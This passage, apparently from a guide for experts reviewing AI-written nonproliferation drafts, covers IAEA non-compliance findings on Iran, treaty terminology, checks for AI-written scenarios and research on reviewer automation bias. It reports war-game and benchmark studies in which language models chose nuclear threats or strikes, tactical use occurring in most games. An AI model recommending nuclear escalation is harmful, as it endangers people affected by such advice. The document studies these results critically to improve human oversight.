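Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that a state has not complied, it calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The IAEA Statute does not define "non-compliance". Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, notes that the term appears in neither the NPT nor INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive agreements. He reads it as a breach serious enough to take to the Security Council. By 2022 the IAEA Board had reported six states for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. South Korea and Egypt had also failed to declare nuclear material or activities, and the Board considered those breaches very serious, but it made no finding of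 non-compliance. A model that treats every failure to declare as non-compliance would wrongly add both countries to the list.

The term "diversion" causes similar trouble. Carlson defines it as using nuclear material for a prohibited purpose, whether or not the state has declared the material. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary describes it more narrowly, as the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility. Carlson argues that this description was only an example. An AI-generated analysis that treated it as the definition would conclude that a state can't divert material it never declared. An expert should check the IAEA's newer edition, published in 2022.

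Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board can act without proof of diversion if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". According to Carlson, the negotiators chose this threshold because they doubted that the IAEA could ever prove diversion. The Board must still consider how much assurance safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to explain. A draft that shortens the phrase to "the IAEA found diversion" reports a decision that the Board did not make.

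### The June 2025 finding on Iran

Iran's case shows how much the inspectors' work, the Board's decision and a government's opinion can differ. Grossi told the Board in a statement published on 9 June 2025 (IAEA, 2025) that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at undeclared locations. The agency had concluded that these locations were part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, but it could not determine whether the related material was still outside safeguards. Grossi left it to the Board to decide whether this amounted to non-compliance.

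Three days later, the IAEA Board adopted the resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. In a separate paragraph, it found that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted. It did not find that Iran had diverted material or was building a weapon. It also postponed reporting Iran to the Security Council. Nineteen of the 35 members voted in favour, according to The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote.

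Even these two official texts differ on the three locations. Grossi's statement names Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, while the resolution lists Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The resolution attributes its list to Grossi's written report of 31 May, so the expert should read that report before the draft names any of the locations.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026), so a draft that dates the referral to June 2025 is 15 months too early. The Arms Control Association's article dates the finding of non-compliance a year too late, to June 2026, and presents it as a result of Iran's refusal to let inspectors into bombed facilities. The Board made the finding in June 2025, the day before the bombing began, so that refusal could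 not have caused it. The June 2026 resolution confirms this order, because it "recalls" the earlier finding. Carlson's list dates the finding in Iran's earlier case to 2006, but the Board made that finding in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006.

A separate legal question is whether Iran has refused to cooperate since the bombing. In November 2026 Reuters reported that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities. Whether this counts as a refusal depends partly on Iran's reasons, and Iran's ambassador to the IAEA has said that safe access is "materially impossible" because of the strikes. Carlson notes that a major safety problem can justify limiting access for a time, but that INFCIRC/153 then requires the state and the agency to promptly arrange another way for the agency to do its work. A draft that calls the lack of access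 a breach should therefore state whether Iran tried to make such an arrangement.

Governments have drawn opposite conclusions from the same reports. Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* argues that the country's programme must be peaceful because nobody has produced evidence that Iran diverted material for military use. A lack of such evidence would not settle the matter, because the IAEA has also been unable to verify that no diversion took place. After the September 2026 vote, the US ambassador, speaking also for Britain, France and Germany, called the referral necessary to hold Iran to account. Russia, China and Iran said it "lacks a legal basis". A draft can report any of these positions if it names the government that holds it.

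The United States also publishes its own compliance judgements every year. According to the U.S. State Department (2024), they rely on evidence from intelligence agencies and on contacts with other countries, and the Director of National Intelligence has to concur. An outside analyst can usually trace a judgement to the published report but not to the evidence behind it. These judgements can go further than the Board's. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* quotes an earlier report in which the State Department wrote that any intentional failure by Iran to declare nuclear material would violate both its safeguards agreement and Article III of the NPT. The Board's June 2025 finding concerns only the safeguards agreement, so the draft can't cite the Board for the claim that Iran violated the NPT.

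### Chemical and biological weapons

For chemical weapons, the expert can also look for a treaty body's findings. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires member states to declare relevant chemicals and facilities every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) covers declarations up to 31 March 2026. A state whose declaration was missing on that date may have submitted it since, and a late declaration is not evidence of a weapon.

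The OPCW inspects declared sites and can investigate alleged use of chemical weapons, and a member state can request a challenge inspection of another member's territory. The expert has to check the mandate of each investigation, because some OPCW teams establish only whether someone used a chemical weapon, while others identify who did. National judgements also need separate attribution. Rosa Hernández and Quinn (2022), in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, report that the State Department found that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to uphold their commitments under the chemical weapons treaty. If a draft attributes that finding to the OPCW, the expert needs an OPCW document for each of the four countries to support it.

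The Biological Weapons Convention has no body that verifies compliance. Member states exchange information each year, but nobody inspects their facilities to check it. A state can complain to the Security Council, and the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use. Most claims about compliance are therefore judgements by governments. For example, Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reports the US conclusion that North Korea violates Articles I and II of the convention. An AI-generated draft that repeats this conclusion should attribute it to the United States and give its date. The expert checking the draft can confirm that the United States reached the conclusion, but has no inspection report to compare it with.

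The same term can mean different things in different treaties. In nuclear safeguards, diversion means taking material out of peaceful use. Article II of the Biological Weapons Convention requires states to destroy their weapons and agents or "divert" them to peaceful purposes. If a model applies the nuclear meaning to a biological case, it could wrongly report a state as violating the treaty when the state is doing what Article II requires.

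## Checking scenario narratives

A scenario narrative can use every treaty term correctly and still describe a crisis that could not happen. An expert can check its real facts, such as a reporting deadline, against sources, but cannot do this for invented events. If guards in the story turn inspectors away from a gate, the expert can only judge whether the earlier events could lead to that.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), a study of whether models can detect plot holes, lists five kinds: contradictions of established facts, people acting against their motives, factual errors such as anachronisms, impossible events and unresolved storylines. A reviewer who traces sources can find the factual errors but little else. Finding the rest requires common sense and knowledge of the world.

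### Four checks and an inspection dispute

An impossible step can undermine everything after it, so the expert looks for those first and leaves the branches until the main story works:

1. Is each step physically possible, and does whoever takes it have the authority to do so?
2. Do the dates, durations and deadlines fit together?
3. Does each actor know only what they could have learned by then?
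4. Which plausible branches are missing?

Suppose a training office wants a short exercise about an imaginary State Y and an imaginary inspection agency. The designers set three rules. The agency must give 24 hours' notice of a visit, only its board can find a state in breach, and nobody outside the agency has seen its satellite images. The model writes:

> On Monday at 09:00 the agency notifies State Y that it will inspect a warehouse beside a declared laboratory. Two inspectors leave the capital by car at 10:00 and reach the site, 700 kilometres away, at 14:00. Guards turn them away. The chief inspector declares State Y in breach of its agreement. That evening the foreign minister, angry that the agency photographed a lorry leaving the warehouse, refuses all further visits. On Thursday the agency's board meets to decide how to respond.

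The inspectors would have to average 175 kilometres an hour, so they need a plane or a later arrival. The chief inspector also cannot declare a breach, but can report the refusal, and the board can make a finding on Thursday.

A worse problem with the timeline is that the inspectors arrive 19 hours early. Notice was given at 09:00 on Monday, so they may not enter until 09:00 on Tuesday, and the guards are entitled to turn them away. An official trained on this story would learn to treat a lawful refusal as a breach. Moving the arrival to Tuesday morning fixes both the drive and the notice period.

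Errors of this kind are common in long AI-written fiction. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had another model look for contradictions. Most contradictions involved factual details or timing, and longer stories contained more. The best system, GPT-5 with reasoning, averaged about one contradiction in every 11 stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about one in every three. Today's models may well do better. But a checker that compares a story only with itself would miss the early arrival unless the text also mentioned the 24-hour rule, so an office that uses one should also give it the exercise rules.

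The third check is whether characters act only on information they could have. The foreign minister fails it because he is angry about a photograph that only the agency has seen. If someone leaked the photograph to him, the narrative should include the leak. Models are prone to this mistake because their instructions usually describe the whole situation, including each side's secrets. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested for it with 480 scenes, each paired with a version that differed only in the hidden fact, so that lucky guesses could be subtracted. Across 11 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), characters repeated speech in a language they didn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. For speech they couldn't hear, the figure was 72 points. Five of six commercial models rarely made the mistake,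 but it returned in one of those five when Zhang changed the system instructions, character description, scene layout and question all together.

Most of the models could correctly state what a character had heard, so asking a model whether the minister knows about the photograph is a poor test of what it will write. Telling the model to write as the scene's author barely helped, but replacing each hidden event in the instructions with whatever the character could observe reduced the leaks in open-weight models from 61 points to zero. A scenario office can do the same by generating the minister's lines from a sheet that contains only what State Y knows. This matters most on networks with no outside connection, where an office will probably be running an open-weight model.

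To find missing branches, the expert lists what else the actor could reasonably do at each decision. For example, the guards could phone the ministry and let the inspectors in, State Y could propose the next morning, or the agency could notice its mistake and send a new notice. Three decisions with three options each give $3^3 = 27$ paths, so the expert keeps only those that would make the participants decide differently. The narrative also leaves the lorry unexplained. If no branch gives it an innocent explanation, such as a furniture delivery, participants may come away thinking that a state that refuses a visit is always hiding something.

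### A coherent accident and a faulty analysis

The closest expert test of AI-written scenarios comes from nuclear safety. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, asked Claude Opus 4.1 for two accident scenarios at a nuclear power plant, one straightforward and one with several equipment failures and a smaller crew. Both began with a broken tube in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor turns water into steam. The model received no plant documents. After writing the scenarios, it used IDHEAS-ECA, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method, to carry out a human-reliability analysis, which is a formal study of how operators might fail at their tasks. Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

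Hildebrandt and Arigi judged the scenarios technically coherent, with realistic alarms, procedures and complications, but noted that two of the pressure settings might not belong to the same plant design. The favourable assessment is their own, since the experts commented on the analysis rather than the scenarios.

The experts found that the model's analysis, which looked just as competent, had skipped the steps that should come first: an account of the operation, a timeline and a breakdown of the tasks. It did list six operator tasks that could fail, each with a success criterion, a time window and the relevant procedure. It wrote "teamwork" for what the method calls "interteam coordination", which the experts said this accident typically doesn't require. It rated some influences on the operators as positive, although the method has no positive rating. It also drew conclusions about "dominant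 failure modes" before anyone had calculated a probability.

A reader who knows reactors but not the method would probably notice none of this. The tasks are real, the times are plausible, and a skipped step leaves no visible gap in the prose. A reader who checks the facts and finds them correct is likely to trust the reasoning too. One of the two reviewers, J. Xing, appears to have helped develop the method, and few offices have such a person. An office without one can keep a list of the method's steps and ask to see the result of each. For example, if a nonproliferation scenario ends by naming the "most likely" outcome, the expert asks which other outcomes it was compared with and what evidence distinguished them. If the draft can't provide this information, the ranking has to be removed.

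Two reviewers, one type of accident and one analysis are too few to give an error rate, and there was no human-written analysis for comparison. Hildebrandt and Arigi also don't mention giving the model the method's manual. A newer model given the manual might follow the steps much better. The praise for the scenarios may apply less to nonproliferation work, because plant operators have standard written procedures for this accident. Hardly anything comparable exists for a hidden weapons programme, so a model would have much less to draw on.

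### How the choice of model and wording changes the story

Even a scenario that passes all four checks may depend on which model wrote it. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of model matters. Two experts on the team wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis and 25 each about arms control, proliferation (whether to seek nuclear weapons) and nonproliferation (how strongly to act against another state's programme). Eight models had to recommend one action from a fixed list. The team varied the deciding country, added sentences to the scenario text and shuffled the options. They gave each model every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

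| Subject | Prompts on which all five runs agreed | Pairs of models that differed significantly, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 43% | 27 |
| Arms control | 65% | 10 |
| Nonproliferation | 63% | 5 |
| Proliferation | 99% | 0 |

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, made by Zhipu AI. For about a quarter of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who generates one story from one model could therefore get a nuclear crisis or a conventional one partly by chance.

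The name of the country affected the models' answers more than two added sentences did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when North Korea was deciding and 10% when the United States was. One added sentence said that the state's survival was at stake, and the other mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. The two sentences increased the rate by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five models. Some of the differences between countries may be realistic, since states have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited those policies.

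The nonproliferation results are less informative. Every prompt contained an added sentence, so the team had no plain version for comparison. Models chose the strongest intervention in 22% of answers when Israel was deciding and 9% when the United States was, but these figures may contain a labelling error. In the paper's example nonproliferation scenario, the option labelled "no intervention" is a military operation, and the one labelled "high intervention" is to take no action. If the labels are also reversed in the data, the intervention rates are wrong to some extent, but the agreement between runs is unaffected.

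The benchmark has no correct answers or human answers to compare a model's choices with, so it can't show whether a choice is wise or whether a government would make it. Its fixed options also leave out some courses of action. When the team reran some prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 28 of 72 answers to prompts that weren't about escalation. Fourteen of those 28 answers were about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating only if certain conditions were met, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing didn't allow.

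### The King's College war games

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes 21 war games, run at King's College London, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers. The models' choices built up into a story. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Both then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

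Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 escalate much further and win more often. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak escalation was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Against the other two models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the results can't fully isolate the effect of the deadlines.

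The rules probably explain some of the aggression. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Both sides could see the results of earlier turns, so a model may have kept escalating simply because escalation had gained territory before. An accident rule also occasionally made an action more extreme than the one the player chose. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of this rule.

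King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports the 95% figure but also describes crossing the tactical threshold as "less common" than making threats. Both can be true, because a game counts towards the 95% if either side crosses the threshold once. The games lasted about 16 turns on average. If the chance of crossing were 20% on each turn, 96% of 15-turn games would include a crossing ($1-0.8^{15}$). A long scenario can therefore reach an extreme event simply because it has many turns.

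*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI that such experiments have produced. The games show how three models, since replaced by newer ones, played under one set of rules. No people played the same games, so the results can't show what real leaders would do, with or without a model advising them. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and argues that simulations like this are useful only after researchers have compared them with how people reason.

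### Assumptions first, then several drafts

Since the model and the wording can change the outcome, experts should write down the key assumptions before generating any text. An expert who reads a fluent draft first may adopt its assumptions without noticing. For the inspection exercise, the key assumptions would be the rules, the distances, and what each side knows and wants, with a note of which are uncertain. Intelligence analysts do a similar "key assumptions check". The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends structured techniques to help analysts cope with incomplete information and the limits of their own thinking.

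A written list also gives the model less to invent. Li and colleagues found that most models contradicted themselves more when writing from a minimal plot than when given an outline, an opening or an ending. *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for training security analysts. The alerts, evidence and timeline of an incident are in a fixed data file, and the language model writes only selected pieces of text. In the inspection exercise, the notice period and arrival time would be in such a file, where the model couldn't change them.

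The office then generates the story several times with each of at least two models, changing one detail of the prompt at a time. It might replace a country's name with "State Y", remove a deadline, or cut a sentence about national survival. The expert compares what happens at each decision across the drafts. If the ending changes with the country's name, the expert looks for a documented policy that would explain it, and if there is none, treats the change as an artifact of the model. If the ending changes when the deadline is removed, the office should tell trainers in the exercise notes that the ending depends on the deadline.

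Repeated runs are a weak way to find missing branches. If a model writes a certain branch 10% of the time, five runs will miss it 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), and the office would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model never writes the branch, no number of runs will help, so the experts still need their own list of branches.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a story is plausible. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on open-ended questions and found that different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with the same phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question, and leaves open whether the effect is real. Either explanation is a reason not to count three matching drafts as three opinions.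 Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompting reliably produced more varied answers, which supports changing the framing as well as the model.

### Scenarios meant to provoke thought

Some planners want scenarios to vary. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that adversaries don't always behave logically, and argues that training with unlikely scenarios can be valuable. This is a fair reason not to filter out every surprising draft. A group that meets to question its own assumptions learns little from the most predictable story. Differences between runs would be a fault in a forecast, but they give such a group more to discuss.

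For such a group, the expert doesn't need to check whether the characters behave as expected, but should still check whether events are possible, when they happen and what each character knows. A foreign minister is unlikely to respond to the dispute by inviting television crews into the warehouse, but participants could learn something from deciding how to react. If a chief inspector declares a breach without the authority to do so, they would only learn a rule that doesn't exist.

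## Why expert reviewers miss errors and how to arrange the review

A reviewer can know every check in the previous sections and still miss a mistake, especially after ten pages without one. Part of the reason is automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran the experiments closest to safeguards work. They gave people deliberately faulty machine help and counted the errors those people noticed.

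### Finding a T among Ls

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that used a standard search task from psychology. Each image showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background, and participants had to say whether any of them was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other letters were L-like shapes with an off-centre crossbar. Participants were recruited online and judged 120 images each, 72 of which contained a T.

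In the first experiment, 37 people worked without help. They were right about 80% of the time and found about 74% of the Ts. In the second, 208 people saw a blue box around each letter that a machine had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers had actually placed the boxes themselves to control how often the aid was wrong, and they told participants that it might not always be accurate.

The aid could raise a false alarm by boxing an L, or make an omission by leaving a T unmarked. Participants noticed far fewer of the omissions:

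| Accuracy of the aid | False alarms noticed | Omissions noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% |

A participant can reject a false alarm by looking at one letter, but has to search the whole image to find an unmarked T. For the same reason, omissions in a draft are harder to find than false statements.

Participants also found fewer of the unmarked Ts than people who had no aid, probably because not seeing a box discouraged them from searching. The true effect may be larger than measured, because the second experiment, unlike the first, admitted only workers with a strong record on the recruitment site.

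People still made far fewer mistakes with the aid than without it. With a 90% accurate aid, participants in the second experiment judged 96% of the images correctly, and those in the later experiments, who did not need the strong record, judged 91% to 95% correctly. The aid's own omissions were the hardest errors for them to catch.

### When the machine is usually right

People tend to overlook things that rarely occur, which psychologists call the prevalence effect, and this seems to apply to machine errors too. In the second experiment, participants with a 95% accurate aid answered faster and noticed significantly fewer false alarms than those with a 50% accurate one, although checking only required looking at a single letter. This is a concern for anyone reviewing drafts from current models, which probably make fewer errors than earlier models.

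The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence on omissions. Each participant with the 90% accurate aid saw only four images with a plain omission. In the third experiment, 587 people worked with different mixtures of errors. When every error was an omission, they noticed 48% of the errors with a 70% accurate aid and 37% with a 90% accurate one, but the effect of accuracy was not statistically significant in the lists with a single type of error. An earlier Sandia paper, *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, had described the decline as replicated in both experiments.

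The mix of error types also affected how often participants noticed errors. With the 90% accurate aid, they noticed 89% of false alarms when these made up two-thirds of the errors, and 50% when they made up one-third. They also noticed a larger share of omissions when false alarms were more common (44% against 26%), though that difference could be due to chance. Matzen and colleagues suggest that easily noticed errors keep people alert. If so, reviewers could be less likely to look for omissions in a draft with no obvious errors.

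### What warnings and instructions change

People who were warned about machine errors still missed most of the omissions. In the fifth experiment, with 300 participants, the researchers told one group that the machine might miss Ts, that this was the most worrying kind of error, and that they should look out for it. This group noticed 30% to 32% of the omissions, depending on the aid's accuracy. People given a general warning to look out for machine errors did somewhat better, noticing 35% to 41%. In the fourth experiment, people whose instructions only asked them to categorise every image correctly noticed 20% to 30%.

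Another instruction, which didn't mention machine errors, also helped people find omissions. In the fourth experiment, with 303 participants, the researchers told one group that correctly identifying the images without a T was the most important part of the task. With the 70% accurate aid, this group noticed 51% of the omissions, while people told only to get everything right noticed 28%. The gain was smaller with the more accurate aids. The group given the instruction spent longer on images without a box, so it apparently worked by giving them something specific to do.

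Matzen and colleagues cite a similar result from cancer screening, where warning people about the drawbacks of a detection aid had little effect, but telling them not to use its marks improved their results. An office that wants reviewers to find omissions should therefore assign that search as a separate task, because a notice saying that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough.

Each participant earned two dollars regardless of accuracy. An analyst whose name appears on a report has more reason to look carefully, so the percentages can't serve as estimates for a professional office.

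### Experts, novices and cooling towers

Sandia also used a task closer to safeguards. Participants looked at photographs of real structures and decided whether each showed a hyperboloid cooling tower, the wide-based, narrow-waisted kind found at many power stations. The other structures included smokestacks and windmills. Gastelum and colleagues compared online participants, whom they treated as novices, with a small number of Sandia's nuclear fuel cycle experts.

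The aid was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, novices did worse than they did with no aid, but experts did not. Experts still benefited when it was right. This is encouraging, but the study had so few experts that it could easily have missed a moderate harm to them.

The effect of false alarms also depended on the task. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) found that false alarms reduced participants' accuracy on the letter task only when the aid was at its most accurate, but on the cooling tower task they did so when the aid was 80% accurate. Anyone can check whether a letter is a T, but a novice who isn't sure what counts as a cooling tower may defer to the aid's box. The project's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues), supports this explanation,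 because novices relied on the aid more than experts did for the hardest images. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* recommends testing the effect of machine errors in the setting where people will use the tool.

Expertise helps reviewers catch errors only in their own subject. Gastelum and colleagues expect safeguards staff to judge unfamiliar equipment more as novices would. Similarly, a chemist reviewing a paragraph on Code 3.1 may accept a wrong account of the rule because it sounds right.

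### From pictures to documents

The Sandia search experiments predate current models and used images and simulated aids. A closer parallel is another Sandia study, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023). Its participants were derivative classifiers, technical experts who compare documents with a guide to decide whether they contain classified information. A machine suggested an answer, but it had not written the documents.

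In the first experiment, 14 experts each judged 24 excerpts of about a paragraph, 16 of them classified. The suggestion was right for half the excerpts and wrong for a quarter, and the rest had none. Right suggestions made the experts more accurate and wrong ones made them less accurate. The largest harm came when a machine-learning tool wrongly suggested "unclassified" and displayed the terms behind its decision. Accuracy on those excerpts was 25% lower than on classified excerpts with no suggestion. (The team withheld the actual accuracy figures for security reasons.)

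When a second, rule-based tool wrongly suggested "unclassified", it gave no explanation, and the suggestion had no significant effect. Stites and colleagues conclude that the experts were more likely to go along with a wrong suggestion when the tool gave them more information. That is plausible, but the two suggestions came from different tools, and each expert saw only four wrong suggestions on classified excerpts. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations* (2020) offers some support. It found that some kinds of explanation frequently misled users into trusting wrong answers from a question-answering system. A citation or a line of reasoning in a draft could have the same effect on a reviewer who reads it without opening the source.

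In the second experiment, seven experts read whole documents of up to 113 pages. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut the time by 42%, while wrong ones had no clear effect. Experts were more confident when they accepted a wrong suggestion of "unclassified" than when they correctly rejected it. Seven people are too few for firm conclusions, but an office shouldn't treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the review worked.

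The Google experiment described earlier gives more direct evidence about model-written drafts. It shows that experts find errors in such drafts, but not what share of the errors they find.

Reviewers can't easily judge this share for themselves. Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people with little information about a model's performance rely on it according to how often it agrees with them on questions where they feel confident. Nonproliferation analysts get little feedback on a model's performance, so they may do the same. A reactor engineer who sees that the model describes reactors correctly may trust its paragraph on export law.

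### Trust after an error, confidence scores and explanations

Some researchers have tried to adjust people's trust in a model directly. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, a study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, 68 participants read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The researchers put an error in the third answer. Each participant then received one of three remedies: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a chance to give feedback.

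Trust fell at once, then recovered, quickly at first and more slowly later. This pattern did not differ between the remedies. Some participants said they still distrusted the model after many correct answers. The study measured how people rated the model and its answers, so it doesn't show whether distrustful readers catch more errors.

Sandia tested similar ideas with VAL, a simulated voice assistant for safeguards inspectors. In one task, VAL reported whether the seal on a container showed signs of tampering, and participants looked at the seal and decided whether to keep or replace it. In *Trust in a Safeguards Voice User Interface*, Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2024) varied how VAL expressed its confidence, using words such as "medium" or figures such as 64.8%. The wording made no significant difference to trust. But when VAL was wrong and expressed low confidence, participants were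 more accurate and dismissed false reports of tampering more quickly.

That benefit depends on the machine's confidence being lower when it is wrong, and Lybeck and colleagues warned that this may not hold for language models. Participants trusted VAL more when it indicated where on the seal it had detected tampering. Gastelum and colleagues observe that such explanations can build trust even if they do not affect performance.

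Suggesting a second measurement may be more useful. In *Second Chances*, a 2026 conference paper on VAL, participants who heard these suggestions trusted the assistant more and were better at recognising intact seals, though they took longer over false alarms. In a second task, participants compared VAL's spoken measurements of nuclear material with a list of declared values. Gastelum and colleagues explain that participants could not see the measurements, so they had to rely on VAL or question it. Most reported similar trust whether or not VAL suggested measuring again. In a draft, the equivalent of a second measurement would be a prompt beside a doubtful figure for the reviewer to open the source.

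### Signal detection theory

A reviewer who flags every sentence catches every error but is no help to anyone. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong from a general readiness to accept what a draft says. It needs two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of wrong claims that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of correct claims that the reviewer flags by mistake. The theory then calculates two scores:

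$$d' = z(H)-z(F) \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A higher $d'$ means the reviewer is better at telling wrong claims from right ones, and a $d'$ of 0 means the reviewer does no better than guessing. A positive $c$ means the reviewer leans towards accepting claims, and a negative $c$ means the reviewer leans towards flagging them.

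Suppose three reviewers check a draft with 120 claims, 6 of them wrong. On average, they would get these results:

| Reviewer | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | $d'$ | $c$ | Errors left | Needless flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 11.4 |
| Ben | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 0.6 | 34.2 |
| Carla | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 0.6 | 11.4 |

Ben catches more errors than Ana but is no better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. He is more suspicious, so his colleagues have to recheck 34 correct claims. Carla is better at telling the two apart. If an office wants Ana to work like Ben, it can tell her that missing an error is worse than flagging a correct claim. To work like Carla, she would probably need more time, better access to sources or more knowledge of the subject.

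The distinction also helps in judging whether a warning works. Reviewers who catch more errors after a warning may have become more perceptive or only more suspicious, and the office has to count the needless flags to find out which. Stites and colleagues used $d'$ for this reason in their first experiment. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes using the theory in fields such as nuclear power to compare people's trust in language models with the models' reliability, but it reports no test.

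### Five arrangements for a review

These findings suggest five ways to arrange a review. None of the experiments tested a complete procedure for model-written reports, so each arrangement rests partly on inference:

| Arrangement | What researchers have tested | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| List the expected content before reading the draft. | People told to concentrate on images without a T found more of the unmarked ones. | A written list has the same effect on a document. Argonne's experts used one, but without a comparison group. |
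| Form a view before seeing the model's. | Document reviewers did worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. | Seeing the suggestion later prevents the harm. |
| Plant known errors. | Sandia measured detection this way with images and documents. | The method works in routine reviews, where people know about it. |
| Use a second reviewer with different expertise. | Wrong suggestions harmed novices but not a small group of experts. | Experts in different subjects miss different errors. |
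| Limit the volume per reviewer. | People answered faster when the aid was more accurate, and some stopped checking carefully. | A smaller workload leads to more careful checking. |

Forming a view before reading the draft takes a lot of time if the reviewer does it for every paragraph, so it is best kept for the main judgement. The reviewer reads the key sources, writes a one-sentence answer to the report's question and only then opens the draft. If the two answers differ, the reviewer has to explain why before changing either. Without a written answer, the reviewer can easily believe afterwards that they agreed with the draft all along.

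A colleague plants errors by changing a few claims in a copy of a draft that experts have already checked thoroughly. The changes should include the kinds of error that matter most in this work, such as deleting a qualification, citing a superseded agreement as current or turning "could not verify" into "found a violation". At least one should be an omission. The colleague keeps a list of the changes and marks the copy so that nobody releases it by mistake. The reviewer knows that the office runs such tests but not which drafts contain planted errors.

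A single test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The formulas for $d'$ and $c$ also give no usable value when a rate is 0% or 100%, which often happens when there are only a few errors, so it is better to combine results from several drafts. Each draft should contain few planted errors, because if people notice errors more readily when there are many, a heavily doctored draft will overstate how well the reviewer does in ordinary work.

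How many drafts a reviewer should handle depends on what the office expects of each check. In the earlier example of a 120-claim draft, the 45 checks take seven and a half hours at ten minutes each. A reviewer who has to clear three such drafts a day can spend just over three minutes on each check, and will probably stop opening sources. The office can plant errors in drafts to see whether reviewers catch a smaller share of them as the workload grows.

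### Two reviewers and ten errors

Suppose a draft contains 10 errors and the first reviewer catches 70% of them, leaving 3. If a second reviewer also catches 70%, independently of the first, then on average

$$10\times(1-0.7)\times(1-0.7)=0.9$$

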